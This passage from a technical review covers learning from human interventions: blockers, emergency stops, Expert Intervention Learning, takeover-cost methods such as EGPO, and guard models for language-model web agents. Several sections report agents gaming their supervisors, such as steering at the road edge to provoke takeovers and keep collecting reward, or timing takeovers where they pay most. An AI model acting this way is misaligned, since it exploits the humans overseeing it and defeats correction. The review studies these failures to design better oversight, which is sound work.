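Prakash and colleagues emphasise recall because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But recall was high for both blockers, and they differed more in false alarms. The accuracy and precision of the model-free blocker with 750 steps together imply that it blocked more than nine in ten test actions, which is the main reason its recall was perfect. Blocking that often would keep an agent safe but leave it almost unable to move.

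The team then used the 1,000-step blockers during training. On the island, the planning system entered the water 22 times with its blocker and 100 times without. The model-free agent did so 157 times with a blocker and 188 times without. Blocking therefore doesn't explain all of the planning system's advantage, since it also had fewer accidents than the model-free agent without a blocker. The 22 accidents happened even though its blocker had a recall of 100%, presumably because the agent reached situations that the test examples did not cover, as it did in Road Runner.

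### Emergency stops from an expert's path

Ainsworth and colleagues stop the learner automatically, without asking a human to intervene. They record where an expert goes and end the run whenever the learner goes elsewhere. The method needs only the expert's states, so video can be enough.

Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the expert visits state $s$ at least once in an episode. The algorithm records $n$ expert episodes and estimates $h(s)$ as the share of them in which $s$ appears. It then removes states, starting with the least visited, for as long as the sum of their estimated probabilities stays at or below a limit $\xi$. If the learner enters a removed state, the episode ends with no further reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the learner in this restricted environment.

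The guarantee concerns how much reward the restriction can cost. Let each episode last at most $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. If $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_e$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi^*$ the best policy in the world with stops, then

$$J(\pi_e) - J(\hat\pi^*) \;\le\; H \sum_{s\ \text{removed}} h(s).$$

The proof starts from the expert with stops, which loses reward only in episodes where the expert would have entered a removed state. The probability of such an episode is at most the sum of the $h(s)$, and the loss in it is at most $H$. The best policy with stops does at least as well as the expert with stops, so its shortfall can't be larger. If $H$ is 100 and the removed states have a total probability of 0.01, the best policy with stops earns at most one point less than the expert. If the expert never visits a removed state, the best policy with stops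 earns at least as much as the expert.

When the probabilities are estimated from $n$ recordings, the bound becomes $(\xi+\epsilon)H$, and it holds with probability at least $1 - |S|\,e^{-2\epsilon^2 n/|S|^2}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This bound is very conservative. With 16 states, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 74,000 recordings, while ten were enough in the team's experiments on a small grid game.

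In the same game, the team used stops to remove the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit. The agents learned much faster and ended up only slightly worse. In a simulation where a two-legged "cheetah" has to run, many agents without stops flipped onto their backs and scooted along. Simple upper and lower limits on each state variable, taken from the runs of a good policy, prevented this. The experts in these experiments were computed or trained policies, with no human involved.

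The guarantee does not limit how often the learner is harmed. In the earlier example, a car approaches a wall at 2 m/s and needs 2 m to stop. Here the state includes both distance and speed. If the expert always starts braking at 3 m, a learner that keeps its speed leaves the expert's states just after passing 3 m, and an emergency brake triggered there still works. If the expert waits until the last possible moment, at 2 m, the learner leaves the expert's states only when it can no longer stop. The bound on lost reward is the same in both cases. The stops also keep the learner out of harmless states that the expert had no reason to visit. This suits their purpose of speeding up learning, but it makes them a poor record of what is dangerous.

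### Blockers for software agents

These were early results with small networks in toy environments. Many recent blockers guard language-model agents that click through websites or use software tools. These blockers start from pretrained models that already recognise a "delete account" button.

For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators explored 193 websites and labeled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Posting a public review is high-risk, for example, and adding an item to a shopping cart is low-risk. Annotators could correct a label after seeing what the action did, whereas HIRL's supervisor had to judge each action beforehand. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 2,000 of these actions caught 83% of the high-risk actions on sites from its training data and 90% on new sites of familiar kinds. It caught 67% on social and entertainment sites,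 which the training data excluded. Before fine-tuning, it caught about 20%.

The user decides whether the guard should also interrupt for low-risk actions. When it interrupts, the user can approve, reject or change the action. Zheng and colleagues consider the model too unreliable for high-stakes use, since even with 95% recall it would miss one risky action in twenty. It also raises false alarms when an action looks final but isn't, such as a click on a "checkout" button that only opens the next page.

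Unlike annotators, who apply a shared definition of risk, a personal blocker has to predict one particular user's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an assistant may share in imagined situations. Their model predicts a person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and from the decisions of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that the person had refused, which count as missed dangers.

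A stricter confidence threshold raised accuracy to 94.4%, but left about three quarters of the requests for the user to decide. Accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a user's past decisions and 77.7% with a record from one to four queries. Wu and colleagues tested only on firm answers, "always share" or "never share", so everyday requests are probably harder to predict.

Live interventions were even harder to predict. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each used a web agent for 20 tasks and could take control at any time. They fine-tuned language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of the test steps, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention. The published scores imply that it caught 8 of 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms.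 Users intervened to correct errors, to express preferences they had not mentioned, and to help with pages the agent could not handle. The model had to learn all of this from only 1,247 training steps.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless built an agent that asks for help only when a model of this kind predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the original agent. The ratings of the original came from the earlier study, so the comparison lacks a control group.

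Human decisions are expensive to collect, and some developers have turned to labels from other language models. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, had two language models label each action as one to execute, one to ask the user about, or one to refuse. The authors settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Their guard refuses whenever refusal is its most probable answer. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of executing and asking, $p_E$ and $p_A$, and executes the action if

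$$\frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A} \ge \tau.$$

With $p_E = 0.6$ and $p_A = 0.3$, the ratio is 0.67. The guard would then go ahead at $\tau = 0.38$, which best balanced errors for a customer-support ticketing system, and would ask at $\tau = 0.78$, the best value for a password manager. HIRL's threshold has to balance missed dangers against blocked progress, and the option to ask eases that tradeoff when a human is available to answer. On an email service left out of training, the guard refused 93.5% of the actions it should have refused. It also asked unnecessarily on 16.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 5% for services included in training. Because the labels came from models applying a written list of risks, these figures don't show how well the guard would match a supervisor's live decisions.

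*OSGuard* (2026) uses a rule similar to HIRL's for Road Runner. Its guard returns a blocked action to the agent with a short explanation, and the agent tries again from the same state. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, the task ends as a failure, whereas HIRL would let the lowest-scored action through. The guard is a language model that follows written instructions and is not trained on human decisions.

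Recent robotics systems learn when to intervene, but often from a signal other than a record of blocked actions. *UniIntervene* (2026) interrupts a robot arm when its estimated progress stagnates for a while. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also chooses the correction and decides when to return control, and it keeps human takeover as a safety backstop. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) is closer to imitating the supervisor. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such methods, the system learns a value function that approximates the human's rule for intervening, and it requests help when the value indicates that the robot's action departs from the expert's. The analysis of when the system asks for help used a trained program in place of the human expert.

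## Value functions bounded by interventions

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) uses the intervention log to train a single score, which the robot uses to choose its actions. A blocker can only veto an action, so something else has to supply the replacement. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced EIL for logs of takeovers. Their longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning*, added proofs and further tests.

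EIL assumes that the supervisor takes over exactly when the robot leaves her good-enough region, written $G$ below.

### A score that only has to find a boundary

A robot needs the expert's advice in every state to learn the best action in each. But Spencer and colleagues argue that a supervisor often just wants the robot to drive well enough that she can leave it alone, and for that it only has to learn the boundary of $G$.

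EIL gives every state-action pair a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. A high score is therefore bad, the reverse of $Q$ in the earlier formulas. Pairs inside $G$ should score at most a threshold $B$, and all other pairs should score above it. The boundary is the level set $Q_\theta = B$. The choice of $B$ is arbitrary, since adding a constant to every score shifts the threshold by the same amount. Spencer and colleagues used 0.

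EIL's score is a value function only in a loose sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a step has to equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and this requirement carries information about a later crash back to the actions that led to it. EIL drops the requirement, which makes the score easy to fit, but any information about later consequences then has to come from the labels or from the actions themselves.

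### Three constraints from one episode

Suppose the learner drives for a while, then the expert takes over and recovers. EIL treats the last part of the learner's driving as bad and everything before it as good enough. Each step of the recovery becomes an intervention pair, and the learner should copy the action in it. The first steps of the recovery can also count as bad, because a skidding car is in a bad state even if the human is steering well.

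| Pairs | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | $Q_\theta(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\; Q_\theta(s,a)-B)$ |
| Bad | $Q_\theta(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\; B-Q_\theta(s,a))$ |
| Intervention | $Q_\theta(s,a) < Q_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'}\max(0,\; Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a'))$ |

These are hinge losses, which are zero while a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation. A plain count of broken constraints would give training no slope to follow. If $\ell_B$ is the loss from the good-enough and bad pairs and $\ell_C$ the loss from the intervention pairs, training minimises

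$$\ell = \ell_B + \lambda\,\ell_C .$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the robot learns only the boundary. With a very large $\lambda$ it learns only to copy recoveries, which is what HG-DAgger does. Spencer and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

### One update by hand

Take the car that approaches a wall at 2 m/s, and give it two actions with invented scores:

$$Q(d,\text{keep speed}) = u - d, \qquad Q(d,\text{brake}) = w,$$

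where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres. With $B = 0$, keeping speed is good enough as long as $d \ge u$, so $u$ is the learned boundary. Start with $u = 2.5$ and $w = 0$. The car then brakes once it is closer than 2.5 m.

The supervisor takes over at 3 m and brakes. The log starts at 6 m and has one step every 0.2 m. If the bad window is five steps long, the ten steps from 6.0 to 4.2 m are good enough and the five from 4.0 to 3.2 m are bad. For simplicity, this example uses only the first step of her recovery, braking at 3.0 m.

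The good-enough steps all score below 0 and add no loss. The bad steps should score above 0 but fall short by 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, which adds 5.5 to the loss. At 3.0 m, keeping speed scores −0.5 and braking scores 0, so the supervisor's action looks worse by 0.5, which brings the total loss to 6.0.

Raising $u$ reduces all six of these losses at the same rate, so the slope of the total loss with respect to $u$ is −6. Its slope with respect to $w$ is +1. A gradient step of size 0.1 gives $u = 3.1$ and $w = -0.1$, and the loss falls to 2.5. A few more steps bring $u$ to 4.0, where the loss is zero. The car now first brakes at 4.0 m, where the supervisor decided to act.

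If the car instead learns only by copying the recovery, three gradient steps from the same start remove the intervention loss, and the car then first brakes at 3.0 m. It has learned exactly what the supervisor did there, but she decides to take over at 4 m, so she will keep intervening.

The result was good because the five-step window happened to match her reaction time. A window of ten steps would have put the boundary at 5 m. The takeover was also a false alarm, since the original car would have stopped by itself before the wall. EIL learns the boundary where the supervisor loses patience or confidence, which may lie well inside the safe set.

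### Training while the data keep changing

Each update changes how the robot drives and therefore which situations it meets, so a score fitted to earlier driving may do badly on the new driving. To address this, EIL adapts DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) developed for the same problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In DAgger, an expert labels every state the learner visits with the right action. EIL keeps the theory but replaces those labels with ones inferred from the takeovers.

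The theory treats training as a game played in rounds. In round $i$, the robot drives with parameters $\theta_i$. The pairs it visits define a function $\ell_i(\theta)$, the average loss that any parameters $\theta$ would have on that round's data. The learner then chooses $\theta_{i+1}$ to minimise the sum of all the losses so far, a rule called Follow-the-Leader. In practice this means retraining on everything collected to date. After $N$ rounds, the learner's average regret is

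$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta_i) \;-\; \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta).$$

The subtracted term, $\varepsilon_N$, is the loss of the best single choice of parameters in hindsight. The theorem states that at least one of the parameter settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ has an expected loss, on the driving it produces itself, of at most

$$\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N .$$

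The guarantee holds because the best of the $N$ learners does at least as well as their average, which equals $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ by the definition of regret. For example, if the learners' average loss over ten rounds is 0.30 and the best fixed parameters would have averaged 0.05, the regret is 0.25 and at least one learner has a loss of 0.30 or less. As the regret shrinks over further rounds, the guarantee approaches $\varepsilon_N$.

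Spencer and colleagues apply the theorem to each part of the loss separately. With $\ell_B$ alone, they conclude that Boolean feedback such as emergency stops is enough to learn a near-optimal policy. With $\ell_C$ alone, the guarantee covers only how well the robot imitates the expert during rescues, not how often the robot needs rescuing. With both, the guarantee covers their weighted sum.

The claim about emergency stops is stronger than the inequality supports. The loss measures whether the robot scores its situation correctly. A car 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s can no longer avoid hitting it, so if the robot scores every action above $B$, those scores are correct and it incurs no boundary loss. A low loss therefore means that the robot recognises the boundary on the roads it drives, but the robot can still cross it. The bad window helps keep the robot inside the boundary by marking the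 approach to trouble as bad too.

All three published losses are also zero when every score equals $B$, even though the robot then cannot tell any two actions apart. In the small-car experiments, $B$ was 0 and the score was a weighted sum of features, so setting all the weights to zero would have given a perfect fit. The fixed slope of −1 rules this out in the worked example. Spencer and colleagues' regret rate, roughly $1/N$, holds for losses that curve upwards everywhere, but hinge losses have straight stretches. The usual repair, a small penalty on the squared weights, would make the all-zero solution the only optimum. Requiring bad pairs to score at least $B+1$ would rule this solution out. Training can also avoid it by starting from other weights and stopping once the constraints hold, which is presumably why the experiments worked.

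### Learning to be rescued

A small example shows how copying recoveries can go wrong. The robot starts in state $s_0$ and can go left or right. Going left leads to $s_1$, which is outside the good-enough region, so the expert takes over there and demonstrates going left. If the robot goes right at $s_0$, the expert never has to intervene. Spencer and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to each bad state and to each action that differs from the expert's during an intervention.

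| Action at $s_0$ | Action at $s_1$ | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for rescue actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger uses only the last column, where three of the four policies tie at zero. It may therefore learn to go left in both states, which copies the rescue perfectly but means the robot needs rescuing in every episode. EIL also uses the penalty for bad states, so it goes right at $s_0$. A robot that goes right in both states would take the wrong action at $s_1$, but it never reaches that state.

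The example assumes that the learner has no other data about $s_0$. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) is designed to start from ordinary demonstrations, which stay in the training set. A demonstration that passes through $s_0$ would show the expert going right and break the tie. In their driving experiments, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues collected 10,000 expert labels before the first takeover, then up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. They collected fewer in the last round because the learner was by then avoiding the unsafe states without help. The counterexample therefore proves that copying recoveries can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens when good demonstrations come first.

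Kelly and colleagues also derived a boundary from the takeovers, though they didn't train the policy on it. Their learner was a group of neural networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed whenever the human took control. They used the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, the trained car had about twelve times as many collisions per metre when it started from states beyond the threshold as from states within it.

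### A small car at a sharp corner

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a 1/10-scale car that followed a rough reference path, which sometimes passed through obstacles. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, each planned 15 steps (about 3 m) ahead. Each manoeuvre's score was a weighted sum of a few features, such as how sharply it curved and how close it came to an obstacle. The team marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, to match the planning horizon. Because the features describe where a manoeuvre leads, the score reflected some of the future consequences that the theory leaves out.

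In simulation, EIL learned faster than behavioural cloning (plain imitation of demonstrations), DAgger and HG-DAgger, measured by either expert samples or steps driven. The simulated expert was a program that used the same features and the same form of score as the learner, so the learner could represent the expert's boundary exactly, which is not guaranteed with a human supervisor.

On the real car, a person supervised a sharp right turn and was told to intervene as consistently as possible for collisions and jerky steering. Every method started with very bad weights and one complete demonstration. The sample columns in the table give the number of steps needed before the car reliably avoided collisions. The remaining columns describe its driving after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

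| Method | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 28% fewer expert samples than EIL and half as much driving, so its supervisor had less to watch. But it weaved through the turn, and its driving was about 60% jerkier. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the supervisor had not intervened. Behavioural cloning produced the smoothest driving but never learned to avoid collisions, so smoothness alone is weak evidence of good driving.

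In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer and colleagues concluded from these numbers that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. The longer paper describes the same results as a clear boost from also using the times when the supervisor did not intervene. The earlier wording fits better, because EIL improved driving quality but made slower progress towards safety, and the evidence comes from a single corner, with no measure of variation between runs.

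### Eager, passive and erratic supervisors

How much the learner sees depends on the supervisor's threshold for intervening. In the simulated driving task, Spencer and colleagues varied the score at which the programmed expert stepped in and compared the learners after 200 time steps. An intermediate threshold gave the best combination of low error and few expert samples. An expert that intervened too readily took over before the learner could make varied mistakes, and had to do much of the driving. At the extreme, the expert always drives and the method becomes behavioural cloning. With a threshold that was too lenient, the expert almost never intervened, so the learner received almost no corrections or demonstrations.

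They advise supervisors who can be patient to intervene less. That suits a toy car, but with a full-size car near pedestrians, supervision is meant to prevent the same varied mistakes that speed up learning, so the best threshold for learning may be too lax for safety. The measure of error was also stricter than EIL's aim, because it compared the learner's actions with the expert's best ones, and a robot can stay good enough without matching them.

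A further test used an inconsistent expert, a trained neural network, in a racing game shown as an 8-by-8 image. The network's scores determined both how it drove and when it took over, and it often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, then both plateaued. The learner received the output of the expert's hidden layer and could in principle have reproduced its scores, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the plateau. Mislabelled bad steps can't be the whole explanation either, because HG-DAgger doesn't use them. The expert's driving and the timing of its interventions were both imperfect, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

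Contradictory labels raise the theorem's $\varepsilon_N$, the loss that remains even with the best parameters. More rounds of training reduce regret but not $\varepsilon_N$.

### How well real supervisors fit

Spencer and colleagues trained their human supervisor to be consistent, but ordinary drivers are less consistent. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, considered interactive imitation learning for a speed-control system and rejected it for this reason. Their group had found earlier that commuters intervene reliably in a few particular bends but not in similar ones. A score based on speed and curvature would therefore receive opposite labels for nearly identical situations.

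They kept EIL's idea that the problem starts before the driver takes over, but stored a preferred speed for each stretch of road instead of learning a general rule. Their algorithm extends each pedal press back in time by half its duration, up to three seconds, and then averages the driver's speed with the system's own, because people tend to overcorrect. In a simulator study with 43 people, the share of driving time with an intervention in effect fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone drove the adaptive version second, so practice may account for part of the drop. The system also learned from accidental interventions, which the affected drivers found irritating to undo. The work addressed comfort on a known route, whereas a safety rule has to work on roads where the driver has never corrected the system.

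EIL also depends on a prompt takeover, because it labels every step before the bad window as acceptable. If the supervisor takes over too late for the window to include the mistake, EIL labels the mistake as acceptable too. Zhu and colleagues saw this on their simulated highway, where every test run of the EIL-trained car ended early. The car was the fastest in the comparison but covered only a quarter of the distance that the HG-DAgger car did. They attribute the failure to a cost function that assigned too low a cost to risky driving, even though EIL labeled only the steps outside a 30-step window as acceptable. Their method also uses a fixed window before the takeover, but it can assign different costs to the steps inside it.

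Spencer and colleagues report that a badly chosen window makes EIL's performance fall gradually towards that of HG-DAgger. This was true for a small car with a consistent supervisor, but in Zhu and colleagues' highway task, EIL did much worse than HG-DAgger. A wrong label does more harm than a missing one if it teaches the car that driving fast into traffic is acceptable.

Even with a perfect window, the method assumes that the good-enough region is a fixed set of states and actions. The experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues casts doubt on this, since people intervened after progress had stalled, largely regardless of the current action. The same movement in the same place could then be acceptable in a run that is going well but unacceptable in one that has been stuck for several seconds. No score $Q_\theta(s,a)$ can represent both judgements unless the state includes some recent history.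 *MILE* raises a related objection, that such methods learn from the absence of intervention without modelling why the supervisor didn't intervene. She may dislike what the robot is doing but not think it worth the effort of taking over, and a robot can also avoid intervention by doing nothing useful.

Another weakness is that the constraint on recoveries requires the human's action to score better than every alternative. Across about 40,000 steps of human control, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the policies their robots eventually learned preferred different actions from the human's, with values at least as high. They suggest that the robot had often found another way to do the task, such as grasping an object from the other side. EIL would penalise that alternative wherever the human had demonstrated her own method. Lowering $\lambda$ softens the penalty, but Spencer and colleagues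 warn that a very low $\lambda$ slows learning because it wastes the demonstrations.

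## Takeovers as a cost in constrained reinforcement learning

Unlike EIL, most reinforcement learning methods use a reward for completing the task, so they need a way to weigh progress against takeovers. One way is to treat takeovers as the cost in a CMDP.

### The price of a takeover

Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 at each step where a takeover begins and 0 everywhere else. Ignoring discounting, the expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ is then the average number of takeovers per episode. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return and $\xi$ the budget, the usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and solves

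$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \xi\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each takeover costs $\lambda$ units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price with a step size $\beta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\pi) - \xi)\big).$$

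Suppose the agent causes four takeovers an episode, the budget is one and $\beta$ is 0.1. The multiplier rises by $0.1 \times (4-1) = 0.3$. If it was 0.5 before, each takeover now subtracts 0.8 from the agent's reward, so a risky shortcut that earns 0.6 extra but provokes one takeover is no longer worth taking. If the next episode has no takeovers, the multiplier falls by 0.1.

The alternative to a budget is a fixed penalty, like the constant weight on human interventions in the objective of *UniIntervene*. The designer chooses the weight and finds out afterwards how many takeovers it leads to. A budget lets the designer choose the number of takeovers directly, and training finds the weight. The budget also does not need to change when the rewards are rescaled. If someone doubles all the rewards, a fixed penalty has half as much effect relative to them, whereas the multiplier rises until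 the policy meets the budget again.

A designer who sets a budget of one takeover per episode still accepts several consequences. The constraint holds on average, so nine episodes without takeovers can offset one with ten. All takeovers count equally, whether the car was moving slowly or about to hit someone. When the agent stays below the budget, the penalty per takeover falls until takeovers become worth provoking again, so the agent tends to use its one takeover wherever that earns the most reward.

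A budget of zero avoids this, but the penalty weight on takeovers can then never decrease. If the supervisor raises occasional false alarms, the weight grows indefinitely, and the agent learns to avoid takeovers however much this hurts its performance on the task.

The designer also has to decide whether to count every step under human control or only the start of each takeover. Only the first option assigns a higher cost to a long rescue than to a short one. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of the robot's steps that a human controlled over the last five episodes.

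### A guardian for a learning driver

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, set a limit on takeovers in a driving simulator. Their method, EGPO, pairs the agent with a guardian, which consists of an expert policy and a switch. At every step the agent proposes an action. If the expert policy gives that action a probability density of at least $\eta$, the agent's action is executed and the cost is 0. Otherwise the expert acts and the cost is 1. In the main experiments the expert was a trained program, so the cost measures disagreement with that program and is only a stand-in for danger.

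The agent keeps collecting reward while the expert drives, so without a limit on takeovers, it can earn reward by driving badly enough that the expert steps in. In an experiment without this limit, the agent learned to steer straight for the edge of the road, and it never reached its destination when it drove without the expert.

The constraint allowed 20 intervention steps in an episode of up to 1,500. A separate value network estimated how many interventions would follow each action, so the penalty also applied to earlier actions that led to a takeover. The simple multiplier update made training unstable. It adds up past violations, so the penalty can stay high after the agent has improved and then fall too far. Peng and colleagues replaced it with a PID controller, which combines the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. Without the controller, the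 success rate fell from 85% to 67%.

The table shows how the agents drove on 50 road layouts they had not trained on, with no guardian present. The safety cost mainly counts collisions.

| Method | Success rate | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO without the takeover constraint | 0% | 1.00 |
| EGPO without the task reward | 79% | 0.43 |
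| SAC-Lagrangian (a budget on crashes, no guardian) | 65% | 2.21 |
| Behavioural cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

Behavioural cloning had the lowest safety cost partly because it drove at only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO. The version without a task reward suggests that takeovers alone give the agent most of what it needs. This may not be true of human takeovers, because this guardian checked every action against the expert's preferences.

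Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on failures during training. If $\epsilon$ is the largest chance per step that the expert acts unsafely, the expected discounted number of failures is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Big),$$

where $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions the expert accepts in any state. The first factor alone is the bound for the expert driving by itself. With $\eta = 0.05$, the bracket is at least 21, so the theorem allows the guarded learner far more failures than the expert. The measured safety cost during training was almost zero, which is much better than the theorem promises.

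In a run described in an appendix, a human guardian took over with a paddle on the steering wheel. After 15,000 steps, the agent succeeded in 90% of test episodes and had accumulated a safety cost of about 6 in training. SAC-Lagrangian reached 94%, but took 185,000 steps and accumulated a safety cost of about 450. An agent trained to imitate 15,000 steps of the human's own driving never succeeded. These results are preliminary and come from a single training map with one supervisor. The reported spread of 0.3 in the success rate is what yes-or-no outcomes at 90% produce by themselves, so it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

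An agent also learned to exploit its rescuer when humans supervised throughout. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), an agent trained without an intervention cost again drove straight at the road boundary. The paper's method bases the cost on the cosine similarity between the agent's action and the human's, so a takeover that barely changes the steering incurs only a small cost. The method also worked better when people made frequent, short interventions than a few long ones.

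A guardian that penalises disagreement also limits how good the agent can become. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng et al., 2023) gives the example of a cautious teacher who follows a slow vehicle. Whenever the student tries to overtake, the teacher takes over because the student is acting differently, so the student never overtakes. The paper's guardian instead intervenes only if the teacher estimates that the student's action lowers the expected return by more than a set amount. Students trained this way outperformed imperfect teachers. However, the takeover cost then depends on the quality of the teacher's estimates, and if the teacher overestimates the return from a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, the guardian allows it.

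### Costs inferred from stops

Assigning a cost of 1 to each recorded takeover gives no cost to dangers the agent has not yet met. Poletti and colleagues infer a cost function that can also predict stops where no takeover has been recorded. Each record contains a state, the policy the agent was following and whether the supervisor stopped it. The policy matters because the expected cost $C$ in their model of the supervisor depends on what the agent will do next. A cost at the wall itself can therefore explain a stop 3 m away from it, and the prediction changes once the agent has learned to brake.

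Their formula for the probability of a stop gives the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{\text{stops}} \log\big(1 - e^{-\alpha C}\big) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\text{no stop}} C .$$

The estimated cost of a state rises each time the human stops the agent there and falls with each visit the human lets pass. If $\alpha = 1$ and the human stops the agent on one of ten visits to the same state under the same policy, the best fit is $e^{-C} = 0.9$, or $C \approx 0.105$. The cost of a step is a weighted sum of features taken from the agent's value network, so evidence from one hazard carries over to others with similar features. Poletti and colleagues estimate the weights by Bayesian sampling, which combines the likelihood of the observed stops and unstopped visits with a prior.

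The agent then maximises reward minus estimated cost, with no budget or multiplier. The assumed $\alpha$ determines how heavily cost weighs against reward. If the supervisor is twice as cautious as the model assumes, the fitted cost is twice as large, and the agent gives up twice as much reward to avoid the same hazard.

In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among five hazards. After 500 epochs of ordinary training, a simulated teacher gave it ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 rounds. The robot then collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback, which trained for 5,500 epochs. The teacher followed the same formula that the learner was fitting, so the result shows that the inference works if the model of the supervisor is right.

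### Labels for whole stretches of behaviour

Stopping an agent requires someone to watch it live. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) instead collects labels between rounds of training. An evaluator views a recorded run, cut into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The algorithm, RLSF, must then infer which steps were unsafe.

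If $p(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a step is safe, a segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$. Fitting this product directly is unstable for long segments. Even if each of 500 steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is below 1%. For unsafe segments, Chirra and colleagues therefore replace the term $1-\prod_t p$ in the likelihood with $\prod_t (1-p)$. In effect, every step in an unsafe segment gets the label "unsafe", and the best fit is

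$$p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. Steps with $p$ below one half receive a cost of 1.

For example, a car might pass a harmless point 20 m from a wall in ten runs, each given one label. If six runs end in a crash, the fraction labelled safe, $p$, is 0.4, and the learned cost marks the point as dangerous. If only four do, $p$ is 0.6 and the point has no cost. Truly unsafe steps can occur only in unsafe segments, so with correct labels and enough data, all the errors are false alarms. Chirra and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a policy within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. The assumption of correct labels fails if a tired evaluator labels even one unsafe segment as safe.

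The evaluator also cannot label every run. RLSF converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and shows the evaluator a run only if it contains enough codes that are not in the labelled data. The evaluator therefore gets fewer requests as the agent settles into familiar behaviour. In the comparison of selection methods, this method used about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than 2,000 queries chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty.

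In seven of eleven benchmark tasks, the agent earned at least roughly 80% of the reward from the best run of a constrained learner that knew the true cost. In one task where a simulated robot had to reach a goal past obstacles, the agent earned 24.7 and the constrained learner 26.2, and both stayed within the cost limit of 40. In a task where a car had to circle without leaving a marked area, the agent earned only 9.4 compared with 14.3, which fits the bias towards false alarms. Cost functions learned with a simple point robot also worked for a four-legged one, which earned somewhat less than with the true cost but stayed within the limits.

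These numbers make the method look slightly better than it is. A script with access to the true cost gave all the labels. The obstacle and driving tasks also needed a label for every step, because hazards were brief or because an untrained driver made nearly every longer segment unsafe. Labels for whole episodes were enough only where the rule concerned the agent's position or speed.

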